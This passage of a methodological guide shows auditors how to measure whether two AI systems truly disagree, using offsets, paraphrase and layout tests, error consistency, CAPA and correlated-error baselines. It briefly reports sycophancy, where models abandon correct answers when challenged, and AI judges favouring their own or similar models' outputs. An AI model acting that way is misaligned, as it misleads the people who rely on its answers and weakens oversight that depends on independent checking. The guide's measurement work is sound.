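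On average, only about a third of the variation reflects differences between calls that the models agree on. Another third comes from offsets, which affect the level of the scores but not their order. Without the offsets, the shared part makes up about 52% of the remaining variation (34.4 out of 66.6). This is close to the average rank correlation, as expected, because offsets don't affect a correlation.

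For uncertainty, most of the variation between models comes from offsets, with some models scoring consistently higher than others, so comparing raw scores would greatly overstate how differently the models assess the calls. For political risk, the offsets are small, and almost half the variation comes from particular models scoring particular calls differently. That calculation excludes two models because they gave more than 99% of the calls a political-risk score of exactly zero. The other five gave 12% to 42% of the calls a score above zero.

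The remaining 32.2% is the best place to look for real disagreement, but it also includes run-to-run variation. Each model scored each call only once per measure, so that variation can't be separated out, and 32.2% is an upper limit on disagreement about particular calls.

Averaging the seven models only partly solved the problem. By a common standard, the averages ranked the calls reliably on ten of the thirteen measures but gave reliable score levels on only five. The choice of model could also change a study's conclusion. When Boustanifar and Mansouri related climate-risk scores to share price movements around each call, the estimated effect was negative with some models and positive with others, and it was statistically significant with only one.

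An auditor can detect differences in how the systems use the scale by comparing their rankings as well as their levels. The regulator's systems answer only "acceptable" or "not acceptable", so the auditor could rank the advertisements by how often each system accepts them over repeated runs, or also ask for a score from 0 to 100. Suppose A accepts 150 of the 250 advertisements, B accepts 110, and they conflict on 44. The auditor then counts only A's 110 highest-rated advertisements as accepted by A. If the number of conflicts falls from 44 to 6, most of the original conflicts arose because A has a lower threshold for acceptance than B.

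Whether such a difference is a disagreement depends on whether the instructions define what each rating means. Nobody has defined what a score of 0.6 for "management clarity" means, so a gap between 0.6 and 0.8 may not be a disagreement. But if the advertising rules define "acceptable", a more lenient system is applying the rules differently, and a regulator using it will investigate fewer advertisements. The auditor should then report a difference in strictness, without suggesting that the systems disagree about which advertisements are worse.

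### When explicit rules don't help

Models can disagree even on tasks with exact rules, so vague questions don't explain every conflict. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked models to calculate the specificity ratio, the share of a text's words that are specific. The models were instructed to count seven categories, such as people's names, dates and sums of money, and divide the count by the total number of words. The correlation between models was 0.23, the lowest of the thirteen measures. When the same models simply judged how specific the answers were, the correlation was 0.54.

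The models failed at both steps of the calculation. The median number of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice that figure. According to its responses, DeepSeek estimated the word count by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. Replacing the models' word counts with the true ones raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.47.

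Much of the conflict over this ratio therefore came from faulty arithmetic, not disagreement about the calls. An auditor can catch such errors by asking each system for the parts of its answer (here, the items it counted) and doing the arithmetic with ordinary software. If the conflict disappears, it came from the calculation.

Reading the reasons systems give can also help, though it may not settle why they differ. On a November 2024 call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs might affect the company. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but scored the call 0.00. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that the two models had different implicit definitions of political risk.

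However, their instructions named tariffs as an example of political risk, so Qwen may have failed to follow them. This Qwen was the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, one of the two small models that did worse with more detailed rules in *Observational Equivalence*. The auditor could check by asking Qwen whether tariffs count as political risk under the instructions. If it answers yes and still gives a score of zero, the definition doesn't explain the score.

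### Do models disagree where people do?

Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested whether the models disagreed because the calls were ambiguous. If so, analysts and investors should have disagreed more after the calls that divided the models. But disagreement among the models was not significantly related to the spread or errors of analysts' later forecasts, or to trading volume, price swings or the gap between buying and selling prices. They conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement comes from the models, not the text.

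*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that the texts that divided the students and the models also tended to divide a group of 165 paid online workers. The study therefore treats ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules as a shared source of disagreement.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured human disagreement differently. The students answered the same question about the same text as the models did, while the analysts forecast a company's earnings using whatever else they knew about it. If a manager says clearly that a factory may open late, analysts can agree on what the manager said and still disagree about next quarter's profits. People can also disagree about whether an answer shows "integrity" without changing their forecasts. The lack of a link to forecasts and trading is therefore only weak evidence against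 ambiguity.

The studies also used different models and different kinds of answer. Boustanifar and Mansouri's main results come from cheap, mostly older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while the 13 models in the other study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When Boustanifar and Mansouri had newer models from OpenAI and Google score 250 of the calls, the correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity. For sentiment, it was already 0.91 and hardly changed. Scoring from 0 to 1 also leaves more room for offsets than answering yes or no.

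These differences don't explain all of the disagreement. Even the newer models reached a correlation of only 0.61 on a ratio with an explicit definition. In *Observational Equivalence*, nearly half of the disagreement between models was on texts that the students had agreed about. Ambiguity doesn't easily account for either result, so models probably also differ in ways that people reading the same text do not.

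Neither study tested for ambiguity directly by having several people score the earnings calls using the models' instructions. If the models' disagreements clustered on the calls that divided these people, even after the researchers removed the offsets, ambiguity would be the likelier cause.

An auditor can check for ambiguity by asking three people to answer a sample of the items independently, under the same instructions as the systems. If the people disagree on an item, it needs clearer wording before anyone counts it as a disagreement between A and B. If the people agree and the systems still conflict, ambiguity is a less likely explanation, though the auditor still has to check the wording and the scorer.

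### Wording and layout

To check for sensitivity to wording, the auditor writes several paraphrases of the question and asks someone who hasn't seen the answers to confirm that they mean the same thing. Both systems then answer every version. The auditor can calculate excess disagreement as before, but measures how much each system disagrees with itself by comparing its answers to different wordings.

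Suppose A and B each answer six wordings of the question about the vitamin drink. A accepts the claim under all six. B rejects it under the original wording but accepts it under the other five. On the original wording alone, the excess disagreement is 1, the maximum. Across all the wordings, A and B conflict in one-sixth of comparisons. A's answers never conflict with each other, but B's conflict in one-third of the pairs of different wordings. The average conflict within the two systems is therefore also one-sixth, so the excess is zero, and the original conflict depended entirely on a peculiarity of one wording.

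The layout of a task can affect a model's answers even if the wording stays the same. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions and basic instructions the same but varied whether a model received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, whether it labeled the two categories together or separately and in which order, and whether it also gave a confidence score. Each model ran each of the twelve resulting task designs three times.

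When a model repeated the same design, the median agreement between its runs was 0.91, again corrected for chance. When the design changed, the median was 0.76. The two figures use slightly different formulas, but every model agreed with itself less across designs. Checking only repeated runs would therefore have made the labels look more reliable than they were.

The effect on the totals was large. Depending on the model and the design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The researchers estimated how much each source of variation contributed, as a standard deviation in percentage points:

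| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Task design | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Choice of model | 3.3 | 6.9 |

For offensive language, task design mattered more than model choice. With all these sources of variation included, the variance of the estimated share of offensive tweets was 77 times what sampling tweets alone would produce. For hate speech, it was 111 times.

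Showing tweets in batches raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. An auditor who used only one layout might therefore report that A is stricter than B when another layout would give the opposite result. Layout affects people too, but apparently less. Across comparable designs, the models' totals varied 1.4 times as much as human labellers' totals for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech, although the people and the models did not see the same set of designs.

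The auditor should run both systems with at least two reasonable layouts and several paraphrases. If the difference shrinks below the plan's threshold or changes direction, it comes from the test design rather than the question. Reiter and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their figures don't show how much paraphrasing would add. In *Observational Equivalence*, small changes to the prompt affected most models' labels more on texts the students had disagreed about. An item that fails the paraphrase test may therefore be ambiguous, and the auditor should retest it with defined terms.

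Asking the systems how confident they are cannot replace these tests. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that models agreed slightly less on calls where both were relatively confident, with an average correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.52.

### Faulty reference answers and scorers

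Some conflicts exist only in the scoring. For the 86 conflicts over configuration files from *Doc2CI*, each score measured how closely a model's file resembled an example in the official documentation. The researchers sorted these conflicts by main cause.

| Main cause of the conflict | Cases |
|---|---|
| One output matched the reference answer's level of completeness and the other didn't | 51 |
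| The lower-scoring output was broken | 18 |
| The reference answer was not a suitable configuration file | 15 |
| Both outputs were valid, or the task allowed several answers | 2 |

In one of the 51 cases, the reference answer was a single line that removed all of a program's permissions. GPT-4o wrote that line and scored close to 1. Two CodeLlama models chose the same setting but wrote a complete, valid file around it, and they scored close to 0.

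The instructions partly caused this problem by calling for a configuration that was both "minimal" and "valid". A single line is minimal, but the service can't run it as a file. For one of the four services in the study, GPT-4o wrote fragments 80% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 2%. This difference between two models from the same company is large and consistent, but it is a difference in how they interpreted the instructions. The auditor could test this by asking for "a complete file" and then for "only the lines needed for this setting".

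The researchers drew the 86 cases from 852 tasks with wide gaps in score, so the proportions may not hold for smaller gaps. The proportions still show why an auditor should have people read a sample of the conflicts before reporting a total. A random sample of about 90 gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

Two people should read each apparent conflict independently, without knowing which system wrote which answer. They decide whether the answers conflict and, if not, whether the question, the scale, the reference answer or the scorer made them appear to. The readers won't always agree. In another part of *Doc2CI*, two people rated 77 outputs as usable, partly usable or unusable. Their ratings differed on 11, each time by one step. If the readers often disagree about whether answers conflict, the definition of a conflict is too vague.

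The readers should also check some pairs that the scorer recorded as agreeing, since a scorer can miss real conflicts as well as report false ones. This matters especially with an AI scorer, which may favour answers from models similar to itself.

If the readers find a recurring fault, the auditor should correct the scoring rule and rescore every saved answer, including each system's repeated runs. Deleting only the false conflicts between A and B would leave the same kind of false conflicts in each system's comparison with itself, making the excess too low. The auditor should then test the corrected rule on the held-back items.

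### Challenging the systems

An auditor can also ask A whether it is sure of its answer, or show it B's answer and ask it to reconsider. If A then changes its answer, this does not show that the original disagreement was shallow, because language models often abandon correct answers when a user objects, a tendency known as sycophancy.

Showing a system someone else's work can have a similar effect, even if nobody objects to the system's answer. For example, Gao and Xiao's agents switched measures after reading highly rated reports.

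To measure how much pressure contributes to A's changes of answer, the auditor can add a control. On some items, the auditor shows A the real answer from B. On similar items where A and B originally agreed, the auditor shows A an invented answer that contradicts its own. Both challenges use the same wording, and neither mentions another AI system. If A changed its answer on 40% of the items with B's real answer and 35% of those with an invented one, most of the changes in the first group would probably have happened whatever B had answered.

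A system may never change its answer because it ignores objections, so its persistence alone doesn't prove that the disagreement is deep. The auditor should therefore include some items on which system A is clearly wrong and show it the correct answers. If A still keeps its wrong answers, its persistence on other items isn't evidence that those answers are well founded.

Answers given after a challenge should never replace the original answers in the calculation of excess disagreement. The auditor should save the original answers first, then run each challenge in its own conversation and report the results separately.

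The auditor can learn more by asking each system how it understood the question, without suggesting that its answer is wrong. If A replies that it checked the wording against the advertising rules and B replies that it looked for scientific evidence, the different readings may explain the conflict. Because these replies may not describe how the systems reached their answers, the auditor can test the explanation by putting each reading to both systems in new conversations that don't mention the earlier answers. If A and B then agree on each reading, that supports the explanation, because neither has seen the other's answer or faced an objection.

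## Measuring disagreement against what accuracy alone predicts

After dealing with misread questions and scoring faults, the auditor is left with the rate at which systems A and B give different answers. This rate alone doesn't show whether the systems are unusually alike or unusually different, because accurate systems often agree just by both being right. Two systems that are each right on 99% of items can disagree on at most 2% of them, however different the systems are, while two that are each right half the time could disagree on every item.

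Measured disagreement also depends on the choice of items, because a test made up mostly of settled questions will show little disagreement between any two competent systems. When Gao and Xiao had three models assess the same four published papers, the models agreed where the key choice of method had a textbook answer and disagreed where several methods were defensible.

The auditor therefore needs a baseline, which is the rate of disagreement expected from two unrelated systems with the same accuracies.

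### One example and four measures

Suppose A and B each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 690 | 110 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 (84 with the same wrong answer, 56 with different ones) |

A is right on 80% of the items and B on 75%. If each system has answered several times, the auditor can pair every run of A with every run of B and average the counts.

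Raw disagreement is the share of items on which the two systems' answers differ. Here they differ on 110 + 60 + 56 = 226 items, or 22.6%.

The baseline assumes that the two systems err independently and that a system that errs picks one of the three wrong options at random. Both would be right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of items. Both would be wrong on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, and on a third of those they would pick the same option. They would therefore agree on 61.7% of items and disagree on 38.3%. A and B disagree far less than this, although a report that they "disagree on more than a fifth of questions" makes them sound very different.

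Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It measures how far two systems are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies predict:

Error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. If p and q are the two accuracies, "expected" is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). In the example, the observed share is 0.83 and the expected share is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, so error consistency is (0.83 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.51. Error consistency is 0 if the systems err independently, 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and negative if they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

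Error consistency counts the 56 items that both systems got wrong with different answers as agreement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) partly to correct this. They also wanted to use the probabilities behind the answers, because two nearly identical models can have different top answers, as in the earlier example of 51% against 49%.

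CAPA has the same form as error consistency, with different quantities for observed and expected agreement:

Observed = average over all items of Σ a(c)b(c)

Expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) × m

As in the formula for excess disagreement, a(c) and b(c) are the probabilities A and B assign to answer c. Here p and q are the average probabilities A and B assign to the right option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), which is 1/3 when every question has four options.

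If the auditor has only single answers, each chosen option gets a probability of 1. Observed agreement in the example is then (690 + 84) / 1,000 = 0.774, expected agreement is 0.617, and CAPA is 0.41. Equivalently, CAPA is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, or 1 − 22.6/38.3 = 0.41. For open-ended questions, where unrelated systems would rarely give the same wrong answer, Goel and colleagues recommend leaving out the second term of the expected agreement, which would raise CAPA in the example to 0.435.

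When calculated from probabilities, CAPA compares random draws, so a model that splits its probability between options scores below 1 even against itself. Two identical models that split every two-option item 50/50 would score 0, the same as unrelated models. The auditor should therefore also calculate each system's score against itself.

The fourth measure, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses, is agreement when both systems are wrong. It is the number of items on which they give the same wrong answer divided by the number they both get wrong. In the example, it is 84/140, or 60%, compared with the one third expected if each system picked a wrong option at random.

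| Measure | Example | Unrelated systems | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 22.6% | 38.3% | How much agreement comes from both being right | When someone will act on the answers themselves, or there is no answer key |
| Error consistency | 0.51 | 0 | Which wrong answers the systems gave | When only right-or-wrong marks are available |
| CAPA | 0.41 | 0 | Whether the systems agree on right or wrong answers | For multiple-choice tests with an answer key, especially if probabilities are available |
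| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% | How often both are wrong | When one system will check the other and they share many errors |

### Hard items and tempting answers

These baselines assume that every item is equally hard and every wrong option equally attractive. Neither is true of real tests, so unrelated systems can agree more often than the baselines predict.

A positive error consistency score does not prove a common cause. Suppose two unrelated systems are each right on 95% of 500 easy items and 55% of 500 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. They rarely err on the easy items and often err together on the hard ones, so their error consistency is 0.21.

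A tempting wrong option similarly raises agreement when both systems are wrong. If 70% of all errors fall on one wrong option and 15% on each of the other two, unrelated systems that both err will pick the same option 53.5% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly. With only 140 joint errors, the 95% confidence interval around the example's 60% runs from about 52% to 68%. That range includes 53.5%, so the observed agreement could be due to chance.

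Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate this pull from data. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the other 36 picked the same wrong answer as one another on each question, and used that rate in the baseline. An auditor can do the same with any group of other models that have answered the same questions.

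Tieman and Markou also object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers, while someone who uses a second model as a safeguard cares about what happens when the first one fails. Their own measure takes the items that at least one system gets wrong and calculates the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the example, that is 84 of 310 items, or 27%. Unrelated systems would reach about 4% if wrong options were equally attractive and 7% with the tempting options just described. The observed share is higher than both because A and B are both wrong on 140 items, when their accuracies alone predict only 50. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate failing on the same items from choosing the same wrong answer.

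### Tasks with no known right answer

Without an answer key, the auditor can't calculate error consistency, CAPA or how often the systems agree when both are wrong. The auditor can still calculate raw disagreement, excess disagreement and Cohen's kappa, the older measure from which error consistency derives. Kappa has the same form as error consistency, but its expected agreement comes from how often each system uses each label.

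In the regulator's earlier example, A accepted 150 of 250 advertisements, B accepted 110, and they conflicted on 44, or 17.6%. Two systems whose decisions were unrelated, and that accepted 60% and 44% of advertisements, would conflict on 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 51.2%. Kappa is 1 − 17.6/51.2, or 0.66. This calculation needs labels with a fixed meaning, such as "acceptable", so it doesn't work for options A to D in a multiple-choice test, where the letters mean something different on each question.

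Kappa can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. *CAPRA* (2026), which describes an AI system that gives feedback on software design reports, includes a case where two reviewers judged ten reports on template and tone. One passed nine and the other passed all ten. They agreed on 90% of the reports, but kappa was zero. The auditor should therefore report the raw agreement rate alongside kappa.

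A high kappa doesn't show that two systems are related, because any two competent systems will reject advertisements that clearly break the rules. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that models may agree because they reasoned independently, saw the same test questions in training, or inherited habits from a shared training process. Agreement alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the framework examines the structure of errors instead.

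If the task has no right answers, the auditor can look at errors on a similar task that does. Tieman and Markou suggest another indirect approach, comparing the models' ordinary writing. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing two models' responses together, then adjusted for how often each character appeared. Models whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer failures on the ten benchmarks. Their corrected measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning showed no such pattern. But with similarity in meaning and capability held fixed, the average rank correlation between structural difference and shared failure was only −0.22, so an auditor can learn little about any particular pair from this method.

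### What McNemar's test leaves out

Researchers often use McNemar's test to compare two systems on the same items, and a significant result can look like evidence of disagreement. The test uses only the items that exactly one system got right. In the example there are 110 that only A got right and 60 that only B got right, so the test statistic is:

(110 − 60)² / (110 + 60) = 14.7

The p-value is about 0.0001, which is strong evidence that A is more accurate than B.

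McNemar's test compares how often two systems are right, not whether they give the same answers. If the counts had been 85 and 85, the statistic would have been zero, although raw disagreement would still have been 22.6%. The statistic would also have been zero if each system had been right on 400 items that the other got wrong. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" should therefore specify that it means a difference in accuracy.

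### Reading error consistency

To interpret error consistency, suppose that B copies A's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of items, and that on the rest B is right or wrong independently of A, with the same accuracy as A. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency then equals the share of copied results.

When accuracies differ, the figure needs a correction that depends on which system copies the other. In the example, an error consistency of 0.51 corresponds to B copying A on 56% of items or A copying B on 48%. Copying is only a way to picture the number, since the difficulty example above produced 0.21 without any copying.

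Unequal accuracies also limit the possible values of error consistency. If A is right on 90% of items and B on 70%, error consistency can't exceed 0.41, even if B fails on every item that A fails on. An auditor who expected a maximum of 1 would wrongly conclude that the systems' errors have little in common. For the example's accuracies of 80% and 75%, the possible range is −0.29 to 0.86. The full range from −1 to 1 is possible only when both systems are right half the time, although Klein and colleagues write that it is possible whenever the accuracies are equal. For two systems with 80% accuracy, error consistency can't fall below −0.25, because they don't make enough errors to differ more often.

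Error consistency is unreliable when accuracy is close to perfect. If only one system makes errors, the score is zero no matter how many it makes, and if neither does, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Even when both systems make a few errors, a single item can change the score noticeably. If each system misses 10 of 1,000 items, every miss they share raises the score by about 0.10.

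Klein and colleagues also found that these published scores often lacked confidence intervals. Even with 400 items, the interval is about 0.2 wide. When they recalculated a ranking of 52 image-recognition models by their error consistency with people, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

### Choosing the number of items

Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items and aiming for about 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%. Their advice comes from comparing image classifiers with people, but the same formula applies to language models. An auditor can adapt it to a particular pair of systems as follows.

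1. Run about 100 pilot items to estimate each system's accuracy and how often both are wrong.
2. Decide how precise the result has to be. Telling 0.5 from 0 takes far fewer items than telling 0.5 from 0.4.
3. Simulate the test. Draw A's results at random using its accuracy, let B copy a chosen share of them, and draw the rest of B's results so that B's overall accuracy matches the pilot.
4. Calculate error consistency for the simulated data and repeat a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the values shows how wide the interval is likely to be.
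5. Increase the number of items until that range is narrow enough.

For systems like those in the example, a standard approximation gives intervals about 0.20 wide with 400 items, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 1,600. Halving the width takes four times as many items. An equally narrow interval also takes about four times as many items when both systems are right 95% of the time as when both are right 75% of the time. The regulator's 250 advertisements would be enough to detect a strong overlap in errors but not to measure it precisely.

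The number of joint errors determines how precisely an auditor can estimate how often the systems agree when both are wrong. Estimating a rate near 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 joint errors, or roughly 2,600 items if both systems fail together on 14% of items, as in the example. About 250 items would usually be enough to show that the rate is above one third.

An auditor who wants more errors to compare can add a set of hard items, chosen before seeing either system's answers, and report the results separately. Replacing ordinary complaints with difficult ones in the main test would change the claim, because the test would no longer measure disagreement on ordinary complaints.

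After the real test, the auditor can use the bootstrap described earlier to get a confidence interval for any of these measures. In the example, the intervals would be roughly 0.45 to 0.58 for error consistency and 0.36 to 0.47 for CAPA.

These intervals don't account for scoring errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that an early version of its scorer misread the answers of wordy models. Correcting it changed Llama-4-Maverick's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. Every baseline here that uses accuracy would have shifted too.

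### Judges that favour similar models

CAPA has mainly been used so far to study AI judges, models that mark other models' answers. Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether choosing a different model as judge is enough to avoid favouritism. They had 39 models answer each of 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA score with each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

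The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, although Llama was more accurate on multiple choice (51% against 41%).

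Part of the explanation may be that a judge can't catch an error it would make itself. In the 1,000-item example, someone who used A's answers as the answer key would score B at 77.4% instead of its true 75%, because B matches A on 774 items. Using B's answers as the key would lower A's score from 80% to 77.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this pattern in real data. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, and the overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company or family. The paper advises checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

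The nine judges were versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2 and Ministral, all released in 2024. A later study of medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. This comparison matters because a model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. Hiding the models' names made little difference. These findings support the idea that judges favour familiar output, but they mostly concern a judge's own answers, not those of similar models from other companies.

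### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA score with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend.

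*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Across 349 models on the same leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the figure was 60%, against one third by chance. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures and similar sizes. Both papers use data from the first leaderboard, so their results aren't fully independent.

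Faulty answer keys could produce some of this trend. If the key is wrong on an item, two good models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error. As models improve, their real errors become rarer, so these false ones make up a larger share of the errors counted. An auditor who finds that two strong systems share many errors should have an expert check the key on a sample of those items.

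The models in both papers date from early 2025 or before, but more recent models still share many errors. In Tieman and Markou's tests, which included GPT-5.6, the corrected measure of shared failure averaged about 0.14, where zero is chance, both for the pairs most similar in meaning and for the least similar. Chen, who works at the company KAIKAKU, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. The averages for models from different developers were almost as high and round to the same figures. For systems of similar accuracy, this correlation is close to error consistency (0.52 against 0.51 in the 1,000-item example).

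Pairwise figures like these can understate how often a larger group fails together. When Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. That result rests on only 17 problems, but an auditor comparing three or more systems should count the items that all of them got wrong instead of estimating the number from pairs.

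The newer studies use different questions and measures, so they don't establish whether errors have kept growing more alike since early 2025. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of the two best-performing models, Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. With 62 tasks, the 95% interval for the 0.12 correlation is roughly −0.13 to 0.36. Even the top of that range is below Chen's averages, so some pairs of strong models may share far fewer errors than the general trend suggests.

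## Allowing for shared training data and shared design

Models from different companies make the same errors far more often than they would by chance, even where nobody has found shared weights that would explain it. Shared training data and shared design are the most likely causes. An auditor can rarely measure either, but can work out how they would distort a claim about disagreement, and can compare A and B with other models that have the same influences.

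### How separately trained systems become alike

Suppose a widely copied web page wrongly states that the advertising rules forbid any mention of the immune system. Developers collect text from the same public web, so both A and B may learn the mistake and reject the vitamin drink's claim. Similarly, if hardly anyone has written about a rule, neither system learns it, and both may apply a better-known rule instead.

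Architecture affects which patterns a model learns easily and how it processes its input. Two models with the same architecture may therefore mishandle a long document in the same way, even if they were trained on different data.

Developers often use similar methods in post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. If the people who rate answers for both developers prefer confident replies, both systems may learn to answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable" when "unsure" would be better.

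Developers also train on text that other models wrote, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the web contains so much of it. If the training data of both A and B includes examples written by a third model, C, both may repeat C's mistakes. The distillation tests described earlier check for one teacher among named candidates, so they can easily miss this.

### What disagreement and agreement imply about errors

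If a question has one right answer, two systems that answer it differently can't both be right. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least their disagreement rate. In the 1,000-item example, A and B disagree on 22.6% of items, so at least one of them must have an error rate of 11.3% or more, but we can't tell which from the disagreement rate alone.

The disagreement rate also sets no upper limit on the errors. A and B are wrong on 20% and 25% of the items, which adds up to 45%, while the disagreement rate is 22.6%. Most of the gap comes from the 84 items on which both gave the same wrong answer, because each of those items counts twice in the 45% and not at all in the disagreement rate. Two identical systems could be wrong on every item without disagreeing.

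An auditor who has no answer key and estimates accuracy from disagreement can overestimate it by assuming that the systems err independently. Under that assumption, if A and B were equally accurate and picked wrong options at random, a disagreement rate of 22.6% would mean that each was right on about 88% of the items. Their true average is 77.5%, so this method would miss almost half of their errors.

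Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. A and B agree on 774 items and are right on 690 of them, or 89%. With the same accuracies and independent errors, they would agree on about 617 items and be right on 600, or 97%. A user who trusts an answer because both systems gave it will be wrong about four times as often as if their errors were independent.

Adding more systems may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), researchers had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in a pair relate. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

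Dependence between the systems' errors also affects the items on which they disagree. Both A and B are wrong on 25% of these items, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. Someone who assumes that one of the two answers must be right will often be choosing between two wrong ones.

### Disagreements between near relatives

When two systems share almost everything, a disagreement between them mostly reflects the few things that differ. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares two systems that sort spoken news stories by topic. One takes in speech directly and the other transcribes it first, but both use the language model Llama-3.1-8B to interpret the words. When both chose a wrong topic, they chose the same one 96% of the time. If they did differ on a story, a misheard word could easily be the cause, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as separate judgments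 of the topic.

A different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, is enough to make two models differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes two AI judges trained from the same base model with the same procedure but different seeds. Their errors were more correlated (0.36 to 0.39) than the average for different models in the same collection (0.24), but the two judges still made many different mistakes.

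If those judges consistently disagreed, the disagreement would be real but caused by chance during training, as in the earlier case of two models trained on the same data. It would suggest that this base model and procedure don't determine the answer, not that two independent examinations of the question reached different conclusions.

A few developers of open models publish several versions that differ only in their random seeds. The auditor can measure how often those versions disagree with each other. If A and B disagree no more often than that, their disagreement could be due to the seed alone.

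### How alike released models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* provides the broadest evidence, covering three datasets. Two are the leaderboards described earlier. For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, then calculated how closely these differences matched between two models.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how much more similar two models' errors are when the models share a feature. The accuracy figures give the change in this similarity when a model's accuracy is one standard deviation higher. For the résumés, "accuracy" means how closely a model's ratings follow the human ones.

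| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items | 12,032 questions | 14,042 questions | 1,800 résumé–job pairs |
| Measure | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement when both are wrong | Correlation of differences from human ratings |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.60 | Not stated |
| Expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 | Not stated |
| Starting value in the regression | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
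| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | Not available | Not available |
| First model's accuracy | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Second model's accuracy | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Extra when both are more accurate | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Variation left unexplained | 66% | 39% | 58.5% |

On HELM, how often two models agree on errors depends much more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. If both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, their agreement on errors is about 14 percentage points higher (0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026) than for two models of average accuracy. Two models from the same company agree only about two points more than two from different companies.

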